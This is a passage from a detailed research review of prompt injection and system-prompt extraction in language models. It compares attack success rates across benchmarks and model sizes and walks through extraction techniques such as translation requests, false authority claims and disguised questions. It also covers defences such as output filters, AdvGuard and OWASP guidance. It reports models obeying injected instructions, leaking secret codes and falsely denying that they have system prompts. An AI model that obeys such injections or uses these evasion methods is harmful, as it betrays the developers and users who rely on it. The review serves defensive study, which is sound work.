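| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 4.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 14.5% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 31.3% | 63.8% |

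A reply that mixes English and French counts against the model even though it doesn't fully obey the user either, so these figures don't equal 100 minus the percentage of replies that fully obey the user.

The benefit of size depends on how the developer lays out the prompt. Llama 70B did better than Llama 8B in the basic layout, and much better when the system message stated its rule emphatically. But it did slightly worse than the 8B model when the system message also repeated the task. The larger model also did worse when Geng and colleagues used longer, more realistic prompts (4.3%, compared with 7.3% for the 8B model).

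GPT-4o-mini followed single rules slightly less often than Llama 70B, but in the basic layout it followed the system message three times as often when instructions conflicted. Training can probably explain this gap, since OpenAI used its hierarchy training in GPT-4o-mini and differences in general ability can't easily account for it. Across all layouts and both kinds of prompt, GPT-4o-mini also did better than GPT-4o (45.8% against 40.8%). GPT-4o was far ahead in IHEval, so the ranking of two models from one company can evidently depend on the kind of conflict.

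### Keeping an assistant to its job

The shop's system prompt limits its assistant to orders. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters keep to such limits. It used 21 system prompts, including one for an assistant that books medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, gave rules for resisting injection and included sample replies.

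Each assistant received 50 relevant questions in English and 3,351 general-knowledge questions that it should refuse. It also received disguised versions of the off-topic questions, which another model had rewritten to look relevant. One fraction problem, for example, became part of an audit of a customer's transaction. The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\mathrm{OS}=\frac{2AR}{A+R},$$

where $A$ is the share of relevant questions the model accepts and $R$ is its average refusal rate for plain and disguised off-topic questions. A model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses nothing.

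Qwen3 is the best family for comparing sizes because it has so many. The table gives the English results with reasoning mode off, and it shows refusals of relevant questions, converted from acceptances.

| Qwen3 model | Refused relevant | Refused plain off-topic | Refused disguised | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26.2% | 36.7% | 2.2% | 30.8 |
| 1.7B | 18.4% | 18.5% | 1.0% | 17.4 |
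| 4B | 1.5% | 59.6% | 9.1% | 50.9 |
| 8B | 12.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 79.3 |
| 14B | 4.1% | 98.6% | 16.4% | 71.9 |
| 30B | 15.4% | 81.9% | 24.0% | 65.1 |
| 32B | 3.7% | 96.5% | 17.5% | 71.6 |
| 235B | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |

The 1.7B model refused relevant and off-topic questions equally often, so it showed no sign of applying the limit. The 4B model clearly distinguished the two, and the 8B model caught nearly every plain off-topic question. Beyond 8B, extra parameters brought little improvement. The 8B model had the highest overall score, partly because it refused readily. It refused one in eight relevant questions, while the 235B model refused one in a hundred.

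Even within this family, the models differ in more than size. The 30B and 235B models, unlike the others, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Reasoning also had large and inconsistent effects. It raised the 30B model's overall score to 88.6 and lowered the 32B model's to 34.2, a bigger change than the one between any two neighbouring sizes in the table.

Results for other model families show why a model's refusal rate should be compared with how often it refuses relevant questions. The 4B Phi-4-mini refused 41.0% of disguised questions, compared with 27.8% for the 15B Phi-4. But it also refused 32.8% of relevant questions and only 35.1% of plain off-topic ones, so whether a question was relevant made little difference. In Hindi, it refused 98.4% of disguised questions and more than half of relevant ones.

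Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every relevant question but refused only 25.5% of the plain off-topic ones and 1.6% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.3-70B refused 69.7% of the plain off-topic questions and 4.2% of the disguised ones. The two gpt-oss models refused disguised questions at nearly the same rate, 35.2% for the 20B model and 35.8% for the 120B.

Disguising off-topic questions also worked on large models. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B together missed about 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (Lei and colleagues give the second figure as 70.72%, but their table shows that this is the increase.) A prompt that referred Llama-3.3-70B back to its system prompt raised its result by 41%, so the model could apply the rules better than it did by default.

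This test shows that very small models may be unable to apply a developer's rule, and that this stops being the main problem somewhere around 4 to 8 billion parameters, at least in Qwen3. It can't show whether a model distinguishes one source from another, because all the questions come from the user.

### Instructions inside documents

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn industrial documents into standard forms. The six tasks included summarising the hazards in a chemical's safety sheet and recording prices from a supplier's offer. In 3,000 trials, the model received an injected instruction, such as to leave out information, change a value or reveal something confidential.

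| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% |

The Claude model was either Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5, since the paper uses both names.

These results are weaker evidence against small open models than they look, because the models differ in more than size and openness. Every open model here is small, every commercial one comes from a company that trains against injection, and the Claude model is about two years newer than most of the others. The difference between the two commercial models is also larger than the difference between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Closed weights can't explain why Claude Sonnet was so much more resistant than GPT-4o, because both models have them.

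The rates also combine two attacks. In half of the trials, the injected instruction was in the document, like the line in the courier's letter. In the other half, Watson and colleagues added it to the end of the prompt itself, where an application would put its own instructions. Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly might obey an instruction there. Attacks in the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for attacks in documents. The paper doesn't break down the document attacks by model, so the figures for the small models may overstate how often they obey instructions injected into documents.

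Claude Sonnet's resistance depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attempts to override its instructions, change the form, leave something out or reveal confidential information succeeded 0% to 5% of the time. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet and every time against GPT-4o. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models resist text that resembles an attack without working out where it came from.

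In one reply, Claude Sonnet warned that a supplier's document contained a suspicious confidential section, and quoted the section's secret reference number. If the shop's assistant did the same with the refund code, 7391, its warning would be sensible but would reveal the code to the customer.

The experiment measured only attacks, not whether the forms were otherwise correct. This omission may matter less than usual for these tasks, because even a 7B model can easily change a price. It matters much more when the attacker wants the model to use tools.

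### Failing at the attacker's task

In the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues measured several models before giving them any defensive training. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack success rate was 3.4% for Qwen3-4B and 26.7% for the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B, which is surprising when these rates are viewed alone.

| Undefended model | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | TaskTracker ASR | SEP ASR |
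|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 3.4% | 13.9% | 97.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout (109B) | 56.7% | 4.9% | 33.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 14.7% | 19.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 26.7% | 30.8% | 98.9% |

On AgentDojo, the models that complete more of the user's tasks also complete more of the attacker's. An attack on an agent can fail at several points, and only one of them has to do with resistance:

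$$\text{ASR}=P(\text{reads the injection})\times P(\text{tries to obey it})\times P(\text{manages to}).$$

Each probability assumes that the previous step happened. Suppose two hypothetical models both attempt to follow 30% of the injections they read. The weaker one opens the right file 60% of the time and gets the attacker's tool call right 20% of the time, so its ASR is $0.6\times0.3\times0.2=3.6\%$. The stronger one succeeds at each of those steps 95% of the time, so its ASR is $0.95\times0.3\times0.95\approx27\%$. The weaker model's ASR is lower only because it fails more often at those two steps, so its ASR would rise if someone made its tools easier to use.

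SEP's stray questions are much easier to act on, and all four models do so at rates between 96% and 100%. Qwen3-4B's low rate on AgentDojo therefore isn't evidence that it ignores instructions in data. The SEP rates are too close to the maximum to rank the models.

Inability to use tools only partly explains why the smaller model follows fewer injections. TaskTracker, a collection of about 31,000 injections in text, needs no tools, and Qwen3-4B still followed them less than half as often as Qwen3.6-27B. The smaller model may have less of a tendency to take up a second task, or it may have trouble doing two tasks in one reply. The two models also belong to different generations, so they differ in training as well as size.

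More capable models aren't necessarily easier to inject. On AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8% of tasks and let through 2.3% of attacks, and GPT-5 completed 80.4% and let through 0.2%. Google and OpenAI may run other defences around these models, so the figures are for whole products. On SEP, which has no dangerous tool calls, attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 52.6% against GPT-5. These products' protections seem to focus on harmful actions and would do less to stop a harmless injected instruction, such as one to add a poem to a summary.

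### A larger test with a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands on a computer. The 40 tasks include fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. The researchers planted 56 attacks in places an agent would come across them, such as file names, documents and the output of earlier commands. Some attacks were meant to steal credentials, and others to create an administrator account or damage the project.

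The table shows selected results from more than 26,000 attacked runs without a defence. A judge model classified each run by whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether the injection had influenced its actions.

| Model | Utility without attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62.5% | 18.7% |
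| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% |

Open and commercial models had nearly the same average ASR, 20.2% for the seven open models and 19.2% for the twelve commercial ones. Not every model faced the same set of attacks, so small differences mean little, but this gap is much smaller than the one Watson and colleagues found when they compared small open models with only two commercial ones. Nguyen and colleagues included several cheap commercial models, and some of those were the easiest to attack. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't in the table because the model's runs often stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

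General ability also predicted ASR poorly. Across 16 of the models, scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, had a correlation of −0.28 with ASR, which would account for about 8% of the variation. The 16 didn't include GPT-5, which is very capable but fairly easy to inject.

GPT-5 often mistook an injected instruction for a necessary step in the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so partial compliance is not limited to small models. GPT-5.4 had the same utility as GPT-5 before the attacks, but less than half its attack success rate (ASR). The difference was smaller on an automatic check for concrete damage, at 25.8% for GPT-5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.4.

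Llama-3.2-3B shows that a model with low utility can still be vulnerable to attacks. It could complete only about one task in six, yet attacks influenced it in 29.9% of runs, and the automatic check found actual damage in 16.2%. Many attacks need only one or two commands, while the user's task may need dozens, so a model can be too weak to complete the user's task but still able to upload a password file.

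Small models also benefited from written warnings. Nguyen and colleagues tested five models on attacks and tasks they chose because the attacks often worked. The average ASR fell from 58.2% to 14.3% when the prompt included a warning to follow only the original task, repeated after every command's output. With the warnings, Qwen3-4B's ASR was 1.4%. Being good at following instructions can also help a model resist attacks, because it can follow an instruction to ignore injected ones. However, the warnings lowered Gemma-3-12B's utility by 16.9 points, and the attacks were static, meaning they weren't adapted to the warnings.

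The program around the model affects the results too. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop may be chance, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had already worked once. Still, these rates apply to a model in a particular program, and the same model may have very different rates in another.

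### Larger and smaller models of one family

Comparing models within a family removes the difference in developer and some of the difference in training. In INFUSE, ASR fell from 18.7% for Gemma-3-12B to 13.8% for Gemma-3-27B. It rose from 20.9% for Qwen2.5-14B to 25.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, while utility under attack stayed at about 63%. The models in each pair are from the same generation. Qwen3-4B was much harder to inject than either Qwen2.5 model, but this comparison is less useful because Qwen3 is newer. The 4B model's newer training, its smaller size or both could explain the difference.

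Across the same 400 combinations of task and attack, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B (95% confidence interval 21.7% to 30.3%) and 29.6% against Llama-3.3-70B (25.3% to 34.2%). The intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. With Meta-SecAlign training, the rates were 11.5% and 7.8%, respectively. Training therefore made much more difference than a nearly ninefold increase in parameters. These results come from researchers outside the group that developed Meta-SecAlign.

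Chen and colleagues ranked three undefended models by how well they follow instructions. From weakest to strongest, they were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. The strongest had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark, which supports the hypothesis that better instruction-following makes a model more vulnerable to prompt injection. But the top two models are the same size and differ in their later training, so the result reflects capability more than size. Chen and colleagues also had to assume that Meta trained all three models similarly.

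Attacks that use a model's gradients succeeded more often against Llama-3.3-70B than against Llama-3.1-8B, both without a defence (98.1% of cases versus 87.0%) and with Meta-SecAlign training (47.1% versus 20.7%). INFUSE's static attacks, however, succeeded less often against the trained 70B model than against the trained 8B model, so which of the two is safer depends on the attack.

A cleaner experiment would give base models of several sizes the same instruction-following training, then test them with injected instructions that even the smallest could carry out. Chen and colleagues considered training models of different sizes this way but lacked the computing resources. Until someone runs such an experiment, a small model's low or high attack success rate can't be attributed to its size.

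## Whether hidden system prompts stay hidden, and whether it matters

A developer can add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to reveal it, which takes less work than training. The developer hopes that an attacker who can't see the rules won't know how to get around them. This helps only if the model keeps the prompt secret and the attacker needs to see it to get around the rules.

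### How researchers score an extraction

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*. They gave 11 models secret prompts from three collections and sent up to 105 requests for the text of each prompt. They wrote five of the requests by hand and used GPT-4 to paraphrase these into another 100.

They scored the results in two ways. An exact match requires every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the attacker's guess. The looser score finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt $p$ and the guess $g$, even with other words in between. It counts the extraction as a success if

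$$\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(p,g)|}{|p|}\geq 0.9,$$

where LCS stands for that longest common subsequence. Other researchers plant a random secret in the prompt and check whether a reply contains it.

These scores can give different results for the same reply. Suppose the shop's system prompt has 100 tokens and the refund code 7391 takes up two of them. A reply that recites everything except the code has 98% overlap, so it counts as a successful extraction even though the code stays secret. If the reply contains only the code, the overlap is 2% and the extraction counts as a failure.

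The table shows averages over the three collections for some of the models.

| Model | Exact match | At least 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) | 53.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 44.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 51.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |

Llama-2-chat and GPT-4 leaked their system prompts even though special tokens separate those prompts from the user's message. Nobody had told the models in this test to keep their prompts secret, so the results show how easily a prompt leaks by default, when reciting it breaks no rule.

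More capable models leaked slightly more of their prompts. Across 11 models, the correlation between MMLU score and the share of prompts leaked was 0.28, which would account for about 8% of the variation.

An attacker also has to know when he has the real prompt, since a model can invent a plausible one. Zhang and colleagues expected real prompts to stay more consistent across requests than invented ones, so they trained a small classifier to use that difference. The guesses it rated with high confidence were correct more than 90% of the time for most of the models they examined, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

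They then tried commercial products, some of which had instructions or filters against leaks. Microsoft's Bing Chat was instructed not to discuss its instructions, but it revealed them in Japanese. The same request in English failed, probably because a filter checked for the English text. They also recovered a text from Claude 3 Sonnet that was close to an already public version of its prompt, with three sentences missing and one added. Requests in several languages produced the same text, so the prompt may have changed since that version was published.

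Later work found the same weakness in products. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) examined 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT and found 92.2% of them vulnerable to prompt extraction. Outsiders have also published collections of system prompts from more than 30 AI products.

### One secret and 363 models

Serpa and colleagues ran a much broader test, called NEVAN, on models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. They selected the models that read and write text, and had 363 entries after removing duplicates. Every model received the same short system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and instructions never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games, and not to confirm or deny guesses.

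The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and steered by a human researcher. The agent could read each reply and try something else. Software between the agent and the target replaced the secret code with a placeholder, so the agent could tell that an attack had worked without seeing the code. A target counted as captured if the exact code appeared in any reply. There are $62^{16}$, or about $5\times10^{28}$, possible 16-character codes made of digits and upper- and lowercase letters, so no model could have produced the right one by luck.

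The agent captured 296 of the 363 entries. Serpa and colleagues discarded another 17 as unusable, for example because they produced only audio or were no longer available. The remaining 50, which Serpa and colleagues list as pending, answered but never gave the code. The agent captured 86% of the entries that weren't discarded. It also captured four newer models that weren't in the original list.

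Once the agent had captured a model, it moved on to those that were left.

| Stage | New captures |
|---|---|
| Techniques chosen in advance | 234 |
| Techniques from a search of the literature | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about five and a half hours | 59 |
| Researcher steering the agent through the remaining models | 1 |

Among other techniques, the attacker succeeded by asking the model to translate, paraphrase or reformat the instructions, by falsely claiming authority, and by using fictional or technical framings. At least 268 of the 296 successful conversations contained only one message from the attacker, although he had often already tried other techniques on the same model.

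Of the 300 captures, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those used French. The agent tried French first, when every model was still available, and used the other languages only on models that had resisted, so the higher count doesn't mean French is the most effective language.

### What a capture shows

One capture shows that the model revealed that secret in at least one conversation. Serpa and colleagues didn't repeat each attack on each model, so captures don't show how often the same request would work. A model that leaks once in 1,000 attempts and one that leaks every time both count as captured.

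The test also does not show that the model would reveal other kinds of secrets. The system prompt presented the code as a meaningless string, and a model might be less likely to reveal a string identified as a bank password or part of a patient's record. Serpa and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about related models or harmful content, since the test involved neither.

They conclude that a captured model ranked the user's request above the system's instruction at least once. The reply certainly broke the rule, but the reason is less clear. A model translating its own instructions may fail to detect that the translation will contain the code, even if it would give the system message priority when the two openly conflict. But this system prompt mentioned translation by name, which was a clear warning.

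"Eight in ten" is a share of catalogue entries, not of distinct models. GPT-4o appears four times, as three dated versions and a general entry, and some entries are routers that pass the message to another model. The figure also gives equal weight to rarely used and popular models.

The pending entries are harder to interpret. About half are OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and several others are recent models from Anthropic and Google. The steered attempts alone took about 2,700 conversations and produced only one more capture. This is reasonable evidence that these models are harder to attack than those that revealed the code at the first request.

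But a pending model has only withstood the attacks that this agent tried. GPT-5-Mini is pending, yet Guo and colleagues' paid attackers succeeded at more than a third of their tasks against it before its extra training. Those tasks involved other rules, and people may have found approaches that the agent missed.

The scoring can also hide leaks. During the campaign, one of Xiaomi's MiMo models revealed part of the code, which didn't count as a capture. An attacker who has 15 of the 16 characters needs at most 62 guesses for the last one. Serpa and colleagues also found behavior in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is still pending, that might let an attacker test guesses about the code.

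### The small open models

None of the entries recognisable as small open models remained pending. The table groups some of them by the language of the first request that worked.

| First successful request | Models |
|---|---|
| Used French | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral 3B, 8B and 14B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 |
| Used only English | Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-4B, Granite-4.2-8B, gpt-oss-20b |
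| Used another language | Qwen3.5-9B |

The order of the attacks suggests which models resisted longest. The French request came first, so it had presumably failed on the models in the second row. The agent tried other languages only during the five and a half hours it worked alone, so none of the techniques chosen in advance had worked on Qwen3.5-9B.

Llama-3.2-1B resisted extraction longer than Llama-3.2-3B, but perhaps only because it wasn't capable enough to translate its instructions and copy 16 random characters correctly. The larger gpt-oss-20b usually resisted extraction in OpenAI's own test, but in this experiment the agent could keep trying.

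The agent also got Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 to leak their system prompts, so leaking isn't limited to small models. The models that resisted are mostly large, recent and commercial, and their makers train them against such attacks, so the test can't show which of these features protected them.

### Filters and other defences

A developer can also check the reply before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever five words in a row matched the secret prompt. The filter completely blocked their original attack on the three models they tried, including GPT-4. They then asked models to disguise their output in a way the attacker could reverse. This recovered almost nothing from Alpaca-7B, about 35% of prompts from Vicuna-33B and about 72% from Llama-2-chat-70B.

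The small model Alpaca-7B was protected here because it was too weak to follow the instructions for the disguise. Today's small models follow instructions much better, so their owners shouldn't expect the same protection. A five-word filter would also let through a reply that contained only 7391. The shop could block those four digits too, but it couldn't block every way of spelling them out.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared five defences on four open models. It used two attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, that revise their requests in response to the model's replies. For two of the models, the table gives the share of cases in which the attacker recovered text containing the whole prompt.

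| Defence | PLeak, Llama 3.2 | PLeak, Qwen2.5 | LeakAgent, Llama 3.2 | LeakAgent, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 97% | 94% | 98% |
| Protective instructions around the user's message | 61% | 91% | 81% | 95% |
| Output filter | 14% | 29% | 12% | 33% |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 2% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| PromptKeeper | 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| AdvGuard | 2% | 2% | 1% | 9% |

Putting protective instructions before and after the user's message is the easiest defence to set up, but it gave Qwen2.5 almost no protection. Prompt Obfuscation replaces the system prompt with an optimised version that should have the same effect but is hard to turn back into the original. PromptKeeper uses a statistical test to detect replies that leak the system prompt, then regenerates them using a dummy prompt.

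AdvGuard is Nayan and colleagues' own defence. It never sees the system prompt or the replies, only the user's messages. First, a classifier estimates how likely each message is to be an extraction attempt. A message that passes is compared with earlier ones in the session, and the program links it to the most similar if the two are close enough. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request therefore builds up a group $C$ of linked messages, with the score

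$$s_C=\sum_{(q_i,q_j)\in C} w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between two linked messages $q_i$ and $q_j$. If the score is unusually high, a second classifier looks at the pattern of links. A customer who asks ten questions about a broken kettle will also have a high score, and this classifier is supposed to tell him apart from an attacker.

Nayan and colleagues mixed messages from four kinds of attack into five sets of ordinary requests, one attack message to every nine ordinary ones. AdvGuard caught 91.1% to 100% of the attack messages and raised false alarms on at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Two existing filters, PromptGuard and LLM Guard, caught only about 35% and 72% of LeakAgent's messages, respectively. In tests with longer ordinary conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.3% to 3.4% of messages.

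The same rates would look worse in a shop where 10 of every 10,000 messages are attacks. A 3.4% false-alarm rate would produce about 340 false alarms, compared with at most ten detected attacks. Several of the test settings had almost no false alarms, so the true number could be far lower. But after each false alarm, AdvGuard may block the rest of the session.

NEVAN raises more serious doubts about AdvGuard. AdvGuard uses the pattern of links only after 30 related messages, but most of NEVAN's successful conversations had just one message, so only the first classifier could stop them. On its own, that classifier caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests but only 69% in another, so its performance depends heavily on the attacks. All the test messages were in English, while more than half of NEVAN's captures used other languages.

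AdvGuard's designers assume a remote attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. Someone who tests attacks on their own copy of an open model doesn't have to send the series of similar requests that AdvGuard detects.

### Revealing text and acting on text

Even if one of these defences worked perfectly and no customer could ever read the shop's system prompt, the model could still obey the instruction in the courier's letter to write a poem about the sea. The courier doesn't need to know the shop's rules to write that instruction. Because it isn't about the prompt, a model that refuses every question about its prompt could still follow it.

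Suppose a second assistant recites its whole system prompt to anyone who asks but never follows instructions in documents. The courier could learn every rule in the prompt, and his injected line would still fail. If the prompt contains no secrets, this assistant is safer for the customer than the first.

Keeping a system prompt hidden and refusing injected instructions are therefore different abilities, and models don't always have both. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-20b resisted extraction better than gpt-oss-120b but was easier to hijack. V-Steer made Llama-3.1-8B far more obedient to the system message in simple conflicts but hardly better at resisting extraction. Nayan and colleagues point out that a successful injection doesn't show that extraction will succeed, even though attackers can use one to achieve the other.

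Secrecy and obedience to the developer overlap when the developer's rule is to keep something secret. A model that always put the system message above the user would refuse to reveal the code 7391, so extraction tests are a useful measure of whether a model obeys its developer. But a model can learn to refuse questions about its prompt without learning to put the developer's other rules first.

### What an attacker gains from the prompt

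Secrecy could still make injection somewhat harder. If a customer who wants free use of the shop's model knows that the prompt limits the assistant to orders, he can present his request as part of an order, much like the disguised questions in OffTopicEval. If the prompt names the assistant's tools, he also knows which actions to ask for.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of security risks, describes such a case in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. An attacker extracts a system prompt that forbids external links and code execution, then writes an injection to get around those rules.

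If the shop's assistant runs on an open model, an attacker who has the prompt can also practise on a close copy of the assistant. If he doesn't know which model the shop uses, the prompt can help him identify it. Zhang and colleagues gave the extracted prompt to six candidate models and picked the one whose replies most resembled the application's. This identified the right model for 71.7% of 60 test applications, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

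But an attacker may not need the exact words. OWASP says an application's users will almost certainly be able to work out many of its rules from its replies. A few off-topic questions would show that the shop's assistant discusses only orders. A customer could then write his own version of the prompt and practise attacks on it. His copy would be less accurate, so some attacks that worked on it would fail on the shop's assistant.

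This is a good reason for serious tests to assume that the attacker knows the prompt, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested SecPO. If the attacker doesn't know it, a low attack success rate could mean that the model resists injection or only that the attacker had to guess the prompt. Secrecy stops protecting the model as soon as anyone publishes the prompt, and a test in which the attacker knows it measures the protection that would remain.

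To measure how much secrecy helps, an experiment could give two groups of attackers the same model, goals and number of attempts, but show the system prompt to only one group. The difference between their success rates would be the benefit of secrecy for that model. Neither NEVAN nor Nayan and colleagues' study made this comparison, since both stopped once the secret was revealed.

The benefit would probably depend on the goal. It should be close to zero for the poem, which needs no knowledge of the shop, but it could be large for an attack that depends on the exact name of a tool or the exact wording of an exception.

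### Whom secrecy keeps out

If the shop runs the model on its own computer and customers write to it through a website, the customers can't open the file that holds the system prompt. Secrecy is at least possible here, so extracting the prompt is a real attack.

If a software company sells an assistant that runs on the customer's own machine, the customer can look for the prompt on disk or print the text that the program sends to the model. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent this, because the program has to decrypt the prompt before passing it to the model. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret doesn't help either, since the customer can read it without asking the model.

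A person might run a small model privately to summarise his own letters. He wrote the system prompt, so it doesn't need to be hidden from him. The only attacker is whoever wrote a letter, and that person normally never sees the model's output. The attacker would learn the prompt only if the model could send it to him, for example with an email tool. In that case, limiting what the tool can send makes more sense than telling the model to keep the prompt secret.

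A developer who has the model's weights can hide instructions in some ways that customers of a commercial service can't. Nayan and colleagues mention SysVec, a method that turns the instructions into vectors inside the model, leaving no prompt text to recite. Fine-tuning a model for a single task, as JATMO does, also removes the need for a written prompt. Neither method helps against someone who has a copy of the modified model, who can run it without knowing the instructions.

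### OWASP's advice and the developers' case

OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It says the prompt's wording is rarely the real problem. The mistake is, for example, putting a password in the prompt, where a leak can expose it, or letting the model decide who has administrator powers, so that a leak can tell users how to get them.

The advice has since become broader. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of risks for language-model applications, which replaces "system prompt leakage" with "hidden context exposure". According to the security-training company SecureFlag, the new entry covers anything in the model's input that users aren't supposed to see, and the advice is to assume that people can discover it. The entry ranks eighth, while prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top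 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The shop can fix this by taking 7391 out of the system prompt. Staff could type the code into an ordinary form, and a program could check it before approving a refund. The model would never see the code, so no attack on the model could reveal it. The shop should also have the program check each refund's amount, because a model that can approve refunds may approve a bad one for someone who doesn't know the code.

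Developers still have reasons to want confidentiality. Zhang and colleagues note that for many products, the model is publicly available and the prompt distinguishes the product. Someone who copies the prompt can reproduce much of the product's behaviour, and people buy and sell prompts online. A prompt may also contain a company's internal rules, such as when to offer a discount, which would be embarrassing if made public even if they were useless to an attacker.

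An instruction not to reveal the prompt probably prevents some casual leaks, because a curious customer who asks once and gets a refusal may lose interest. The instruction becomes harmful when a developer relies on it and leaves out a check that would have worked. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

OWASP recommends keeping strict control of behaviour outside the model wherever possible. This suits rules about refund codes or amounts of money, which a program can easily check. A program can't easily check whether a reply is polite, or whether a question about kettles is related closely enough to an order, so such rules have to stay in the prompt, and the shop has to accept that someone may read them or get around them.

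### Denying or declining

A model can protect its system prompt by refusing to discuss it or by denying that it exists. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to give some such denials, which are false whenever there is a system prompt.

Having an assistant deny that it has a system prompt is unlikely to stop attackers from looking for one, because nearly everyone who attacks these applications knows that they have system prompts. The lie is more likely to fool an ordinary customer who wants to know whether the shop has told the assistant to favour certain products. A customer who later sees the leaked prompt will also have reason to doubt the assistant's other answers.

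The assistant can protect the same text by openly declining to share it. It can say that it has instructions from the shop that it can't share, and then explain what it can help with. NEVAN's system prompt included a similar instruction to refuse politely and offer other help. An open refusal confirms that a prompt exists, but the attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that.

Honesty becomes harder when the customer asks about the content. If the assistant truthfully answers every yes-or-no question about the code, the customer can halve the number of possible codes with each question. There are 10,000 four-digit codes and $2^{14}=16{,}384$, so 14 questions are enough to find 7391. The assistant therefore has to refuse these questions too, which it can do without lying.

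A model guarding a secret code also has to refuse guesses consistently. If it says "no" to wrong guesses and declines to comment only on the right one, the refusal reveals the code. NEVAN's prompt told models neither to confirm nor to deny a guess, but the attacker later tried looking for differences in how they refused. A small model that follows such a rule most of the time may still reveal a short code to a customer who keeps guessing.

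## Tests on local machines and the finding of partial compliance

Many people attack small models on their home machines and publish the results. They often report that the model does its original task and then also follows the injected instruction. Most of these tests are informal, with few trials and home-made scoring. But they use the same models and programs that a small shop would use, and they often describe the replies in more detail than a large benchmark that reports a single success rate.

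### Qwen 2.5 at three sizes

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Small Language Models*, a write-up on a personal website, tested versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each model had to process web content containing an injected instruction. One attack was a direct command in text hidden from human visitors. Another was falsely presented as coming from Anthropic, which doesn't make Qwen, and a third was disguised as ordinary information about the document.

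The author sorted failures into three kinds. In a complete hijacking, the model abandons its task and follows only the injected instruction. In partial compliance, it attempts both. In a leak, it reveals or describes the hidden content.

| Model | Hidden command | False authority | Disguised as document information | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Hijacked | Partial compliance | Leak | 0 of 3 |
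| 1.5B | Partial compliance | Partial compliance | Resisted | 1 of 3 |
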